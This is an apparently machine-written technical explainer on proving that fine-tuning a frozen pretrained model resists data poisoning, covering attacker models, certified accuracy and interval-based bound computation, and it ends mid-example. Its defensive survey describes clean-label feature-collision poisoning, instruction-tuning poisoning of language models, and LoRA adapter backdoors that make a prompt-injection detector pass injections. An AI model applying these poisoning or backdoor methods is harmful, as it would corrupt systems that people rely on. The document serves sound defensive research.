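# Certifying that fine-tuning on a frozen pretrained model resists data poisoning

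## What is frozen, what is trained, and what a poisoning certificate promises

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large general dataset and training it a little more on a smaller dataset for a specific job. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A poisoning certificate is a proof that an attacker who can alter only a limited part of the training data cannot change some stated fact about the trained model, such as its answer on a particular input. Fine-tuning is a promising place to look for these proofs because they tend to get weaker as the trained part of the model gets bigger, and people who fine-tune often keep most of the model fixed.

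### Backbone, head and adapter

An eye clinic might want software to flag diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. If it has only a few thousand labelled photographs, it can't train a large network from scratch. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) describes medical datasets as small, highly imbalanced and expensive, since labelling them takes specialist knowledge. The clinic therefore starts from an image model that somebody else trained on millions of ordinary pictures. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) takes essentially this approach, with 8,946 retinal photographs for training, three public image models, and three ways of adapting each one.

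It helps to write the model in two parts. The *backbone* φ is the pretrained part, and it turns an input x into a vector of numbers, the *features* z = φ(x). The *head* h turns those features into an answer. The head has adjustable numbers of its own, its weights, which go by the letter θ:

$$f(x) = h_\theta(\varphi(x))$$

The simplest head is a single linear layer. It computes one score per class, s = Wz + b, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Final-layer training, also known as linear probing, keeps φ frozen and trains only W and b. One of the backbones in the retinal study, a small vision transformer, outputs 384 features per photograph. A linear head for two classes (disease, no disease) then has 384 × 2 weights plus 2 offsets, or 770 trainable parameters, compared with about 22 million frozen parameters in the backbone.

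Training the last few layers means the frozen backbone stops a few layers earlier and the head is a small neural network. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) adapted a steering model for self-driving cars this way. They froze its image-processing layers and trained the dense layers at the end on video with difficult lighting.

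Adapters reach inside the backbone. The best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one of the backbone's large weight matrices, W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here A has r rows and B has r columns, the rank r is small, and α is a scaling constant. Training changes A and B but not W₀. A 384 × 384 matrix W₀ has 147,456 entries, while A and B at rank 8 have 6,144 in total. Verma and colleagues used rank 8, attached these pairs to matrices in the attention layers (where a transformer relates one part of the image to another), and trained the head along with them.

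The features now change, which makes proofs harder. When A and B change, φ(x) changes for every photograph, including the ones nobody has tampered with.

Freezing sometimes reduces accuracy. Verma and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). On held-out photographs from the same collection, the best of their nine combinations used LoRA and reached 0.758. On a separate collection of 366 photographs, fine-tuning every weight did best, at 0.920. The amount of data seems to matter too. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites a skin-lesion benchmark in which LoRA overtook full fine-tuning once the training set shrank to about 80% of its full size. A clinic with little data may well want to freeze most of the model even without a poisoning certificate.

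### Poisoned data, and why freezing is no cure

Partner hospitals send the clinic photographs, contractors label them, and some may come from a public collection that strangers can add to. Any of these people could slip in mislabelled or doctored examples. Some attackers only want to lower overall accuracy. Others want the model to misread one particular patient's photograph, or want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain pattern (the trigger). The certifier has to make assumptions about how much an attacker can alter, and whether they can change images or only labels.

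Researchers have repeatedly poisoned fine-tuning data in the lab. The survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) describes work in which Wan and colleagues changed how a model treated phrases they chose by adding malicious examples to its fine-tuning data.

Freezing the backbone does not by itself prevent poisoning. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) froze all of a vision transformer except the head, then trained the head on data with some corrupted labels and unaltered images. With 150 corrupted labels, the backdoor worked 1.6% of the time. With 1,500, it worked 40.2% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 95.42% to 94.27%, a drop few people would investigate.

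Freezing the pretrained model weakens some attacks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) found that existing attacks on a fixed backbone could succeed when the attacker was allowed to alter inputs at will but failed under constraints, and that one popular method became much less effective. These results cover only the attacks that were tested, so they don't guarantee resistance to others.

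### From surviving attacks to ruling them out

Most defences against poisoning have been shown to work only against known attacks. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) describe an "arms race" in which each defence stops those attacks and then somebody designs a new one. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports a test close to the clinic's situation. A backbone was hardened by training it against simulated poisons, then only its last layer was retrained on poisoned data, with no further protection. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, give or take about 9 percentage points. That figure applies only to the attack tested. An attacker who had studied the defence might do much better, and passing more tests cannot rule that out.

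A certificate has to cover the attacks nobody has thought of yet. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, write the condition like this:

$$\forall\, \tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D): \quad \tilde{\theta} = M(\tilde{D}) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\tilde{\theta})$$

D is the training data as the clinic received it, and 𝒯(D) is the set of all datasets the assumed attacker could have turned D into. M is the training procedure, and P is the property to be certified, such as "this scan is classified as diseased". A certificate guarantees that P holds whichever dataset in 𝒯(D) the clinic trains on. The model trained on D itself is the *nominal model*. When the clinic trains only a head, M returns only head weights and the backbone φ is the same for every dataset, so the proof takes φ as given, including any hidden flaws.

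Nobody can establish such a guarantee by trying every possible attack. If the attacker may flip up to ten of the 8,946 labels in the retinal training set, there are about 9 × 10³² possible datasets, and each would need its own training run.

The more familiar proofs about neural networks keep the weights fixed and let the input vary a little. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) compares this with poisoning, where the weights vary and the certifier has to enclose every set of weights that training could reach. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues make this manageable by assuming that the attacker cannot influence the order of the training examples, the starting weights or settings such as the learning rate. Their certificate therefore applies to one specific training run, and retraining with a different random seed requires a new proof.

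### Sound, complete, and "not certified"

A method is *sound* if it never certifies anything false, and *complete* if it certifies everything that is true. Soundness is essential because a certificate from an unsound method may be false. Completeness is optional and takes a lot of computation, so most practical methods give it up and analyze a worst case that is worse than anything a real attacker could achieve. If the property holds in that worst case, it also holds against the real attacker.

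In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first sound and complete method for models trained by gradient descent, the standard step-by-step way of adjusting weights. The method finds the best possible attack and the matching guarantee in one calculation. They tested it on linear models with at most a few hundred training examples. On a toy problem with 100 training points, an hour of computing per case was enough to find the exact answer only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels.

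In the same experiments, the existing incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting, which the paper attributes to the small datasets. When an incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may be vulnerable or safe, so a certified accuracy of 0% doesn't mean that an attacker could make the model wrong on every input.

### Stable, correct, and how to count

A certificate for the nominal model's prediction on one of the clinic's scans is a proof that no allowed poisoning can change that prediction. The prediction is then called *certified stable*. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses the same idea for language models, where an output is k-stable if no dataset within k changes of the original leads to a different output.

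Under the definition in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021), the robustness claim must hold whether or not the prediction is correct, so a prediction can be certified stable and still be wrong. A prediction is *certified correct* when it is certified stable and matches the true label. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs whose predictions are certified correct.

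Here are ten made-up test scans from the clinic, for some fixed attacker:

| Scan | True label | Nominal prediction | Certified stable? | Certified correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | disease | yes | yes |
| 2 | healthy | healthy | yes | yes |
| 3 | healthy | healthy | yes | yes |
| 4 | disease | disease | yes | yes |
| 5 | healthy | healthy | yes | yes |
| 6 | disease | disease | yes | yes |
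| 7 | healthy | healthy | no | no |
| 8 | disease | disease | no | no |
| 9 | disease | healthy | yes | no |
| 10 | healthy | disease | no | no |

The nominal model gets eight of the ten scans right, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Seven predictions are certified stable, and six of those are correct, so the certified accuracy is 60%. No attack within the budget can reduce accuracy on these ten scans below 60%.

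On scan 9, the model misses a case of disease, and the proof shows that no allowed change to the training data would have made it catch the disease. A clinic that reported the share of stable predictions, 70%, would be counting that miss as a success.

The 60% may understate the true worst-case accuracy, because the certificates cover one scan at a time but the attacker gets only one poisoned dataset. If the budget is enough to flip scan 7 or scan 8 but never both at once, the worst case would be 70%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives an extreme example with two test inputs, where the attacker can flip either but not both. Certifying each input separately gives 0%, but the worst attack still leaves accuracy at 50%.

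That paper calls the scan-by-scan share "certified fraction" and uses "certified accuracy" for the worst case over the whole test set. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) instead uses "certified accuracy" for the scan-by-scan share, which is the sense defined above. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which quantity each paper reports.

### Why freezing should help, and the methods on offer

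If the clinic trains only the head, poisoning elsewhere in the dataset cannot change the features of any clean photograph. Training changes only the head's weights, 770 in the example, so a proof involves far fewer parameters.

Several families of methods can produce such proofs. Abstract Gradient Training uses parameter intervals, and mixed-integer programming can replace or tighten these intervals. Other families rely on random label noise, differential privacy, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data, or trimmed distances between feature vectors, as in FCert. For label flipping alone, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives exact certificates for infinitely wide networks.

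## Choosing the attacker to certify against

A certificate covers only the datasets in 𝒯(D), so the clinic must choose that set before it computes anything. A narrow set makes the proof easier but may leave out real attackers, while a broad one may make it impossible to certify any prediction. A frozen backbone changes this trade-off because it makes some attackers much easier to certify against than others.

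### Three attackers

Every attacker here can alter at most n training examples, and the clinic doesn't know which ones. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues define the bounded attacker as one who picks any set I of up to n examples and changes each input x and label y by a limited amount:

$$\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \|\tilde{y}_i - y_i\|_q \le \nu, \qquad i \in I,\; |I| \le n$$

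The attacker can change an input by at most ε and a label by at most ν. The subscripts p and q specify how to measure these changes. With p = ∞, for example, ε is the most that any single pixel can change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, few reviewers would notice an edit with ε = 2.

The label-only attacker has ε = 0. The photographs stay as they were, but up to n labels can become any other label.

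The substitution attacker throws out a set S of up to n examples and puts the same number of new ones in their place:

$$\tilde{D} = (D \setminus S) \cup \tilde{S}, \qquad |S| = |\tilde{S}| \le n$$

A substitution attacker can replace training examples with anything, including pictures that don't show an eye. Since this attacker can do whatever a label-only or bounded attacker can, a certificate against n substitutions also covers n changed labels and n small edits, but a certificate against n changed labels doesn't cover substitutions.

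Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, its starting weights, the data and the training settings. Real attackers rarely know all of that, but a proof that relies on any of it staying secret no longer holds if an attacker learns it.

The certificate still holds if the data was already poisoned when the clinic received it, because each of these changes can be reversed. If at most n of the clinic's examples are poisoned, the clean dataset it should have received is also in 𝒯(D). A certified stable prediction is therefore the same one the clean data would have produced in that training run.

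### Three goals

The certifier expresses each of the attacker's possible goals as a quantity the attacker tries to make large, then proves an upper limit on it. Let f be the model trained on the poisoned dataset D̃, and take k test photographs. An attacker who wants general damage tries to raise the average loss, which is the penalty for wrong answers:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

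An attacker who wants chosen errors tries to push predictions out of a *safe set* Sᵢ, the answers that the clinic would accept for photograph i. The symbol 𝟙 counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) \notin S_i\big]$$

The safe set lets the certifier treat some mistakes as worse than others. In a driving example from Sosnin and colleagues (2024), a car may safely mistake a lane marking for a person, but not the reverse. The clinic might accept only "disease" for a diseased eye but either answer for a healthy one, since a false alarm leads only to a second look. If k = 1 and the safe set contains only the nominal prediction, proving that this quantity is 0 is the same as certifying that the prediction is stable.

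An attacker who wants a backdoor also gets to change the test photograph. V(xᵢ) is the set of all versions of photograph i that the attacker could make by adding a trigger:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, x^* \in V(x_i):\; f(x^*) \notin S_i\big]$$

### What a frozen backbone does to each attacker

An attacker who can change only labels is the simplest case. The clinic runs its 8,946 photographs through the backbone once and stores the features. It then trains the head on a table with 384 columns of exact feature values and one column of labels the attacker may have changed.

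Label changes can still do a lot of damage. On a toy two-class problem, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) found that the bounds were about as wide with five changed labels as with small edits to 200 inputs. Flipping a label changes it from 0 to 1 or back, while editing an input changes it by at most ε. In regression, where the model predicts a number, label changes were the weaker attack for equal ε and ν.

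Bounded attackers can change the photographs, so the certifier has to work out how much the features can change. Suppose one feature is max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂), where pixels x₁ and x₂ have values 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the feature is 0.4. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01, the feature can change by at most 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05, so it lies between 0.35 and 0.45. The certifier does this for every feature in every layer until it has a lower and an upper limit for each number the backbone outputs. Because the backbone never changes, the certifier only has to do this once per photograph, however long the head trains.

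Sosnin and colleagues note that these limits tend to widen exponentially with depth. A vision transformer has many layers, so the limits at its output may be too wide to be useful. In their medical imaging experiment, Sosnin and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and pretrained it specifically to resist input changes. A clinic that downloads a standard backbone usually can't pretrain it this way.

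For the substitution attacker, the certifier can avoid analyzing the backbone by assuming that the attacker can insert any feature vector. This is sound because the backbone turns every image into some feature vector, and the proof covers all of them. The certificate may be looser as a result, since some of those vectors may not come from any image. The certifier also needs a limit on how much one example can move the head, because an arbitrarily large feature vector could otherwise cause an arbitrarily large update. The usual way to set this limit is gradient clipping, which caps each example's contribution to an update.

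A middle option is to let the attacker move each feature by at most some small δ. This is easy to compute, and it fits best when partner hospitals send stored feature vectors instead of images. But the clinic's attacker edits photographs, and without a bound on how much such an edit can change the backbone's features, nobody knows what size of edit a given δ corresponds to.

### Why a backdoor certificate must cover the test input

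Suppose the clinic proves that no ten changed labels could alter its answers on any of its clean test scans. An attacker might still have used ten changed labels to make the head respond to a small mark in the corner of a scan, since none of the clean scans has the mark. A backdoor certificate therefore has to hold for every combination of a head the attacker could have produced and a version of the test scan in V(x).

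This means the certifier has to analyse the backbone even for a label-only attacker. The training features are still exact, but the features of the test photograph now depend on the trigger. The certifier cannot treat the test features as an arbitrary vector, because almost any linear head can give either answer if its input is unrestricted.

A backdoor certificate may be weak for reasons that have little to do with poisoning. The medical imaging classifier in Sosnin and colleagues' 2024 experiments was already fragile to small changes at test time, and an ε of only 0.009 pushed its certified backdoor accuracy below 50%. The shape of V(x) also determines which triggers the certificate covers. A limit of ε per pixel covers a faint pattern spread across the photograph, but not a bright sticker.

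The clinic could instead certify the model's answer on each photograph as it arrives, including any trigger it contains. If the proof succeeds, no poisoning within the budget changed that answer. The trigger might still fool a model trained on clean data, but that error would come from the model's ordinary fragility rather than from poisoning.

### Feature collisions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that a small ε can be a very weak restriction on an attacker who knows the frozen backbone.

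The attacker chooses a target t, such as the photograph of one diseased eye, and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly choose, such as a healthy eye. The attacker then searches for a poison image p:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

The β term keeps the poison looking like the healthy eye, and the other term pulls its features toward those of the diseased one. An honest specialist labels the poison healthy, so this is called a *clean-label* attack. The head then learns to classify features in that region as healthy, so it misclassifies the target photograph, which the attacker hasn't altered.

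Shafahi and colleagues froze all of InceptionV3, a public image model, except its last layer and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 pictures of each. They repeated the training for each of 1,099 test pictures, adding one poison image each time. The model misclassified all 1,099, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer, while its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The attack also worked every time when they limited each pixel change to 2 on the 255-point scale. A sound certificate against an attacker who can add one such image could have covered almost none of those predictions.

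Those conditions favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit the poison perfectly. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. The clinic's head has 770 parameters and 8,946 training photographs, so it is much less able to fit one unusual example.

Freezing the backbone helped this attack because a frozen backbone can't adjust its features in response to the poison. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a smaller network, the early layers adjusted until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, and a single poison barely moved the boundary between the classes. In that setting, the attack needed about 50 poison images and an additional trick to succeed up to 60% of the time.

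A collision also depends on the backbone. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two images with nearly identical features in one model may be far apart in another. Keeping the choice of backbone secret might therefore stop some attackers, but attackers have only a limited number of popular public models to guess from.

A label-only certificate gives no protection against collisions, because the poisoned examples have correct labels. A bounded certificate covers them in principle, but its feature ranges would have to be wide enough to include the collision, and with ranges that wide it may certify little. A substitution certificate covers them without any analysis of the backbone. If strangers can send the clinic images, substitution is probably the right attack to assume.

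### How large n should be

The most dependable way to set n is to count the examples that an untrusted source supplied. If one contractor labelled 300 of the clinic's photographs, a label-only certificate with n = 300 covers anything that contractor did to those labels. Sosnin and colleagues reasoned by source in their medical imaging experiment, assuming that an attacker could tamper only with examples of one newly added disease, which made up 3,000 of the 6,000 examples in each training batch. With label changes alone, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning once the attacker could mislabel about 600 examples per batch, or 20% of those showing the new disease.

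Sometimes the count comes out too high to certify. Published attacks can then show which values of n are clearly too small.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from pairs of requests and good responses. They mixed 10 poisoned pairs into 1,000 ordinary ones drawn from 20 tasks. The poisoned pairs taught the model to include a chosen kind of detail, such as a particular year or place, in its answers for one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack needed no trigger, and the attacker controlled only the inserted data. Sun and colleagues tested 16 versions of the poison on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

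On the poem task, the chosen detail appeared in 38.8% of answers on average. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version of the attack put it in more than 70% of answers, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The detail appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks on average, and scores on standard tests barely changed, so ordinary checks would probably have missed the attack. The averages on two story-writing tasks were much lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%. In a small test, one version's rate rose from 4.8% to 28.6% when the number of poisoned pairs doubled from 10 to 20.

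The attack's success rate also varied with the fine-tuning method, averaging 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when Sun and colleagues trained every weight. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a small set of parameters, but their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model with fewer trainable parameters is harder to poison because it is easier to certify.

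Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a single-author preprint, looked for the point at which a backdoor takes hold. The adapter's job was to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text sent to a language model. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones so that a trigger phrase would make the adapter label an injection as harmless. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

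| Poisoned examples added | Backdoor success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 31.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% |
| 25 | 100% |

The figures for 15 and 20 are averages over three training runs, and the others are from single runs. Accuracy on clean text stayed around 95%. The threshold depended on the set-up. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 58% success with only five poisoned examples. With 25 poisoned examples, an adapter of rank 8 reached about 53%, while ranks 16 and 32 reached 100%.

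Lelle's attacker makes and publishes the adapter, and so controls the training as well as the data. A poisoning certificate assumes an honest training run, so it cannot protect someone who downloads such an adapter. Lelle's thresholds are still informative about outside attackers who can only tamper with the data, because Lelle planted the backdoor by adding examples and otherwise trained normally.

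The clinic shouldn't copy these numbers directly. They come from language models with adapters, and neither set of experiments varied the amount of clean data, so they can't show whether the count or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more. For the clinic's 8,946 photographs, 1% would be 89 examples and 4% about 360. The two studies also disagree on model size, as Sun and colleagues found no significant link between size and vulnerability. Still, the results suggest that a certificate with n = 3 on a dataset of this kind falls well short of known attacks, and better attacks may need fewer examples than these did.

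### Attackers who return after each update

Many systems are trained repeatedly. The clinic might update its head every few months with new photographs, and an attacker could study the updated model before choosing what to submit next. A certificate for the first training run doesn't cover later runs, because it assumes known starting weights and a single budget. The second run may start from weights that the attacker has already influenced, and the attacker can add more poison.

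The clinic can recover a guarantee by retraining from the original starting weights on all the data so far, with n large enough to cover the poisoned examples from every round. The proof holds for any n poisoned examples, including those an attacker would choose after observing earlier models. The formulation in *Abstract Gradient Training* also allows the clinic to start the next calculation from the whole range of weights left by the last one, but the ranges would then tend to widen with every update.

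Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, take a different approach, for models that learn from one example at a time. At each step there is a fixed probability that the example comes from the attacker, who can see all the weights so far. They prove that the attacker's long-run average damage can't exceed this quantity:

$$\sup_{\theta,\, z} \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)$$

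Here θ denotes the current weights, z the example the attacker would submit, and θ′ the weights after the next update, while ℓ measures the damage. The certifier is free to choose the function λ. Over a long run, the λ terms cancel from one step to the next, so the average of the whole expression equals the average damage. That average can't exceed the expression's largest possible value, so every choice of λ gives a valid limit on the average damage, and the certifier searches for one that makes the limit small.

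Bose and colleagues worked this out for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They also applied it to a linear model that scored how helpful a chatbot's responses were, using features from BERT, a pretrained language model. In their image classification tests, with 1% to 5% of examples poisoned, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified limit. The limit applies to average loss over a long run with clean data from an unchanging source, so the clinic can't use it to determine whether one patient's result is safe.

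With a frozen backbone, the choice of attacker determines the work as follows:

| Attacker | What the certifier must bound | Situation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | The head's weights under up to n changed labels, with exact features | The clinic takes its own photographs and pays contractors to label them |
| Bounded | The features of each training photograph under small edits, then the head's weights | Trusted sources supply the photographs, but someone could make slight edits to the files |
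| Substitution | The head's weights under up to n arbitrary feature vectors and labels, with a cap on each example's influence | Strangers can add images to a public collection |
| Any of these, seeking a backdoor | The features of each test photograph under every allowed trigger, in addition to the above | The attacker can also alter photographs that the model will read in use |
| Adaptive, over many updates | The effect of all poison so far, or the long-run average damage | The clinic regularly updates the head with new submissions |

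## Computing certified bounds for a trained final layer

Once the clinic has chosen an attacker, it still can't retrain its head on every dataset in 𝒯(D). Abstract Gradient Training avoids this by keeping track of weights instead of datasets. While the head trains, the certifier keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight that hold under every allowed poisoning. These limits are the *parameter interval*, written [θ_L, θ_U], and every head the attacker could have caused lies inside it. Let J be whatever the attacker wants to make large, such as the share of unsafe predictions. Then

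$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J\big(M(\tilde{D})\big) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in [\theta_L,\, \theta_U]} J(\theta)$$

The left side is the worst outcome over all the datasets, which nobody can compute directly. The right side is the worst outcome over an interval of weights, which is much easier to bound. The right side can be far larger, because the interval usually contains heads that none of the datasets could produce.

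### One update, with ranges in place of numbers

The clinic's stored features come to about 3.4 million numbers, or 14 megabytes. In one experiment in *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues also trained on features computed in advance. They used the language model GPT-2 to turn each of 40,000 film reviews into 768 numbers, then trained a small network on them.

We treat the head's offset as one more weight, attached to a feature that always equals 1, so each class score is s = w · z. This leaves b free for the batch size, the number of examples used in each training update.

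Before the first update, both limits equal the starting weight, so the interval has zero width. After that, each update starts from a range of possible weights. Suppose each weight lies within r of a midpoint m. The score of a stored example then lies in the range

$$s \in \big[\, m \cdot z - r \cdot |z|,\;\; m \cdot z + r \cdot |z| \,\big]$$

Suppose an example has features 2 and −1, the first weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, and the highest is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.1.

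The certifier then needs a range for the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as a weight rises. Training moves each weight in the opposite direction. For squared loss, here half the squared difference between the score and the label, the gradient is the residual times the features:

$$\delta = (w \cdot z - y)\, z$$

If the label in the example is 1, the residual lies between −0.5 and 0.1. The gradient for the first weight therefore lies between −1.0 and 0.2. For the second weight, whose feature is −1, it lies between −0.1 and 0.5. (Sosnin and colleagues leave out the half, which has the same effect as doubling the step size.)

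Classifiers more often train with cross-entropy, a loss that compares the label with the model's predicted probabilities. The gradient is still a residual times the features, but the residual is now p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a class and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. To get the lowest possible probability of class c, the certifier combines that class's lowest score with the highest score of every rival:

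$$p_c^L = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne c} \exp\big(s_k^U - s_c^L\big)}$$

The upper limit uses the opposite ends. These ranges are especially loose when there are many classes, and Sosnin and colleagues (2024) reported weaker guarantees in that case than for two-class problems or regression.

So far the ranges reflect only the poison in earlier batches. For the current batch, the certifier computes a second gradient range for each example, assuming the attacker has altered that example too. If a label-only attacker can move a label by up to ν, the residual's range grows by ν at each end, and the gradient's range for weight j grows by ν|z_j| at each end. With ν = 1, the first weight's range in the example grows from [−1.0, 0.2] to [−3.0, 2.2]. For a bounded attacker, the features are ranges too, so the certifier multiplies the residual's range by each feature's range, taking the smallest and largest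 of the four products of their endpoints.

The attacker can alter only n examples, so the certifier adds only the n largest of these increases. The upper limit on the average gradient for weight j is

$$\Delta_j^U = \frac{1}{b}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{b} \delta_{ij}^U \;+\; \operatorname{top}_n \big\{ \tilde{\delta}_{ij}^U - \delta_{ij}^U \big\} \right)$$

where δᵁ is an example's upper limit if the attacker left it alone, δ̃ᵁ is its upper limit if the attacker altered it, and top_n adds up the n largest values in the set. The lower limit is the mirror image. For a label-only attacker and squared loss, the second term is just ν times the sum of the n largest values of |z_j| in the batch.

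The certifier does this separately for each weight, so it will usually pick a different set of n examples for different weights. A real attacker must use one set for all the weights, so the limits are still valid but wider than necessary.

The last calculation moves the interval:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\, \Delta^U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\, \Delta^L$$

Here α is the learning rate. Each update subtracts α times the largest possible gradient from the lower limit and α times the smallest from the upper limit. If the limits hold before an update, and the gradient's range covers every batch the attacker could have produced, the limits also hold after it. They hold at the start, when the interval has zero width, so they hold when training ends.

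To certify a prediction, the clinic uses the test photograph's features to compute the range of each class score over the final interval. The prediction is certified stable if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. With a linear head, any looseness comes from the interval, not from this comparison. Each class has its own weights, so a single head in the interval can give one class its lowest score and another its highest.

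A head with several layers needs the same calculation layer by layer, first forward to get the scores and then backward to get the gradients. For the forward part, Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output with linear functions of its input instead of constants. They found that CROWN tended to give tighter bounds for deeper networks, while plain intervals tended to be tighter for shallow, wide ones. In their experiments they computed both and kept whichever was tighter.

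### What n counts

Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker act anew on every batch, so n limits the number of poisoned examples per batch. Suppose the clinic splits its photographs into three batches of 2,982 and certifies with n = 10. The certificate covers 30 poisoned photographs if no batch contains more than 10. But the clinic doesn't know where the poisoned photographs are, and they could all be in one batch, so without further assumptions it can claim protection against only 10 in the whole dataset.

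*Abstract Gradient Training* suggests a way to certify a larger poisoning budget for the whole dataset. If the attacker can't see or influence the order of the data, the poisoned examples should be spread fairly evenly across the batches, so a statistical limit on how many land in any one batch would support the larger budget. The guarantee would then hold with high probability instead of with certainty. The clinic could also train on all 8,946 photographs at every update, which makes the per-batch and dataset budgets equal.

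### Clipping, for attackers who can replace examples

Against a substitution attacker, the interval has finite limits only if something caps each example's gradient. Sosnin and colleagues do this by clipping. In each example's gradient, they replace any number above a chosen level κ with κ and any number below −κ with −κ. If the attacker replaces n examples, the worst case for the upper limit is that the n examples with the smallest gradients disappear and n new ones arrive with a gradient of exactly κ:

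$$\Delta_j^U = \frac{1}{b}\left( \operatorname{top}_{b-n} \big\{ \delta_{ij}^U \big\} + n\kappa \right)$$

The δ here are clipped too, so each lost example had a gradient of at least −κ. Swapping it for one at κ changes the sum by at most 2κ. The attacker can therefore move any coordinate of the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{2 n \kappa}{b}$$

With 60 replaced examples in a batch of 6,000 and κ = 1, poisoning can change each entry of the average gradient by at most 2 × 60 × 1 / 6,000 = 0.02. If the step size is 0.1, the current batch's poison can directly move a weight by at most 0.002 in either direction. After the first update, the weights are uncertain, so the gradients of the 5,940 untouched examples are uncertain too, which adds to the 0.02.

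The certificate applies only if the clinic trained the head with clipping, so the choice of κ affects the real model as well as the proof. A small κ limits the attacker's influence but also shrinks the gradients of clean examples that the head still gets badly wrong. Sosnin and colleagues used values from 0.02 for the film reviews to 0.9 for retinal scans.

Common training software clips by shrinking the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, which keeps its direction the same. Sosnin and colleagues instead clip each number in the gradient separately because that fits better with intervals.

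With cross-entropy, a clinic may not need clipping. The residual p − y always lies between −1 and 1. If the clinic rescales every feature vector to length 1 before training, every feature also lies in that range, so no coordinate of any example's gradient can exceed 1 in absolute value, whatever picture the attacker sends. This works like clipping with κ = 1, but it changes the features instead of the gradients.

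### The method on a single weight

The following example is small enough to check by hand and shows how loose the intervals can get. It doesn't come from a published experiment.

A head has one weight and every example has a single feature equal to 1. There are 100 training labels, all equal to 1, and the attacker can move up to five of them by up to 1 in either direction. Training uses squared loss, all 100 examples at every update, a starting weight of 0.25 and a step size of 0.1. Since the feature is always 1, the gradient is the weight minus the average label, and each update is

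$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.1\,(\theta - \bar{y})$$

The attacker can shift the average label ȳ from 1 to anything between 0.95 and 1.05. In this example, the weight's true range runs from its value after training with ȳ = 0.95 to its value after training with ȳ = 1.05.

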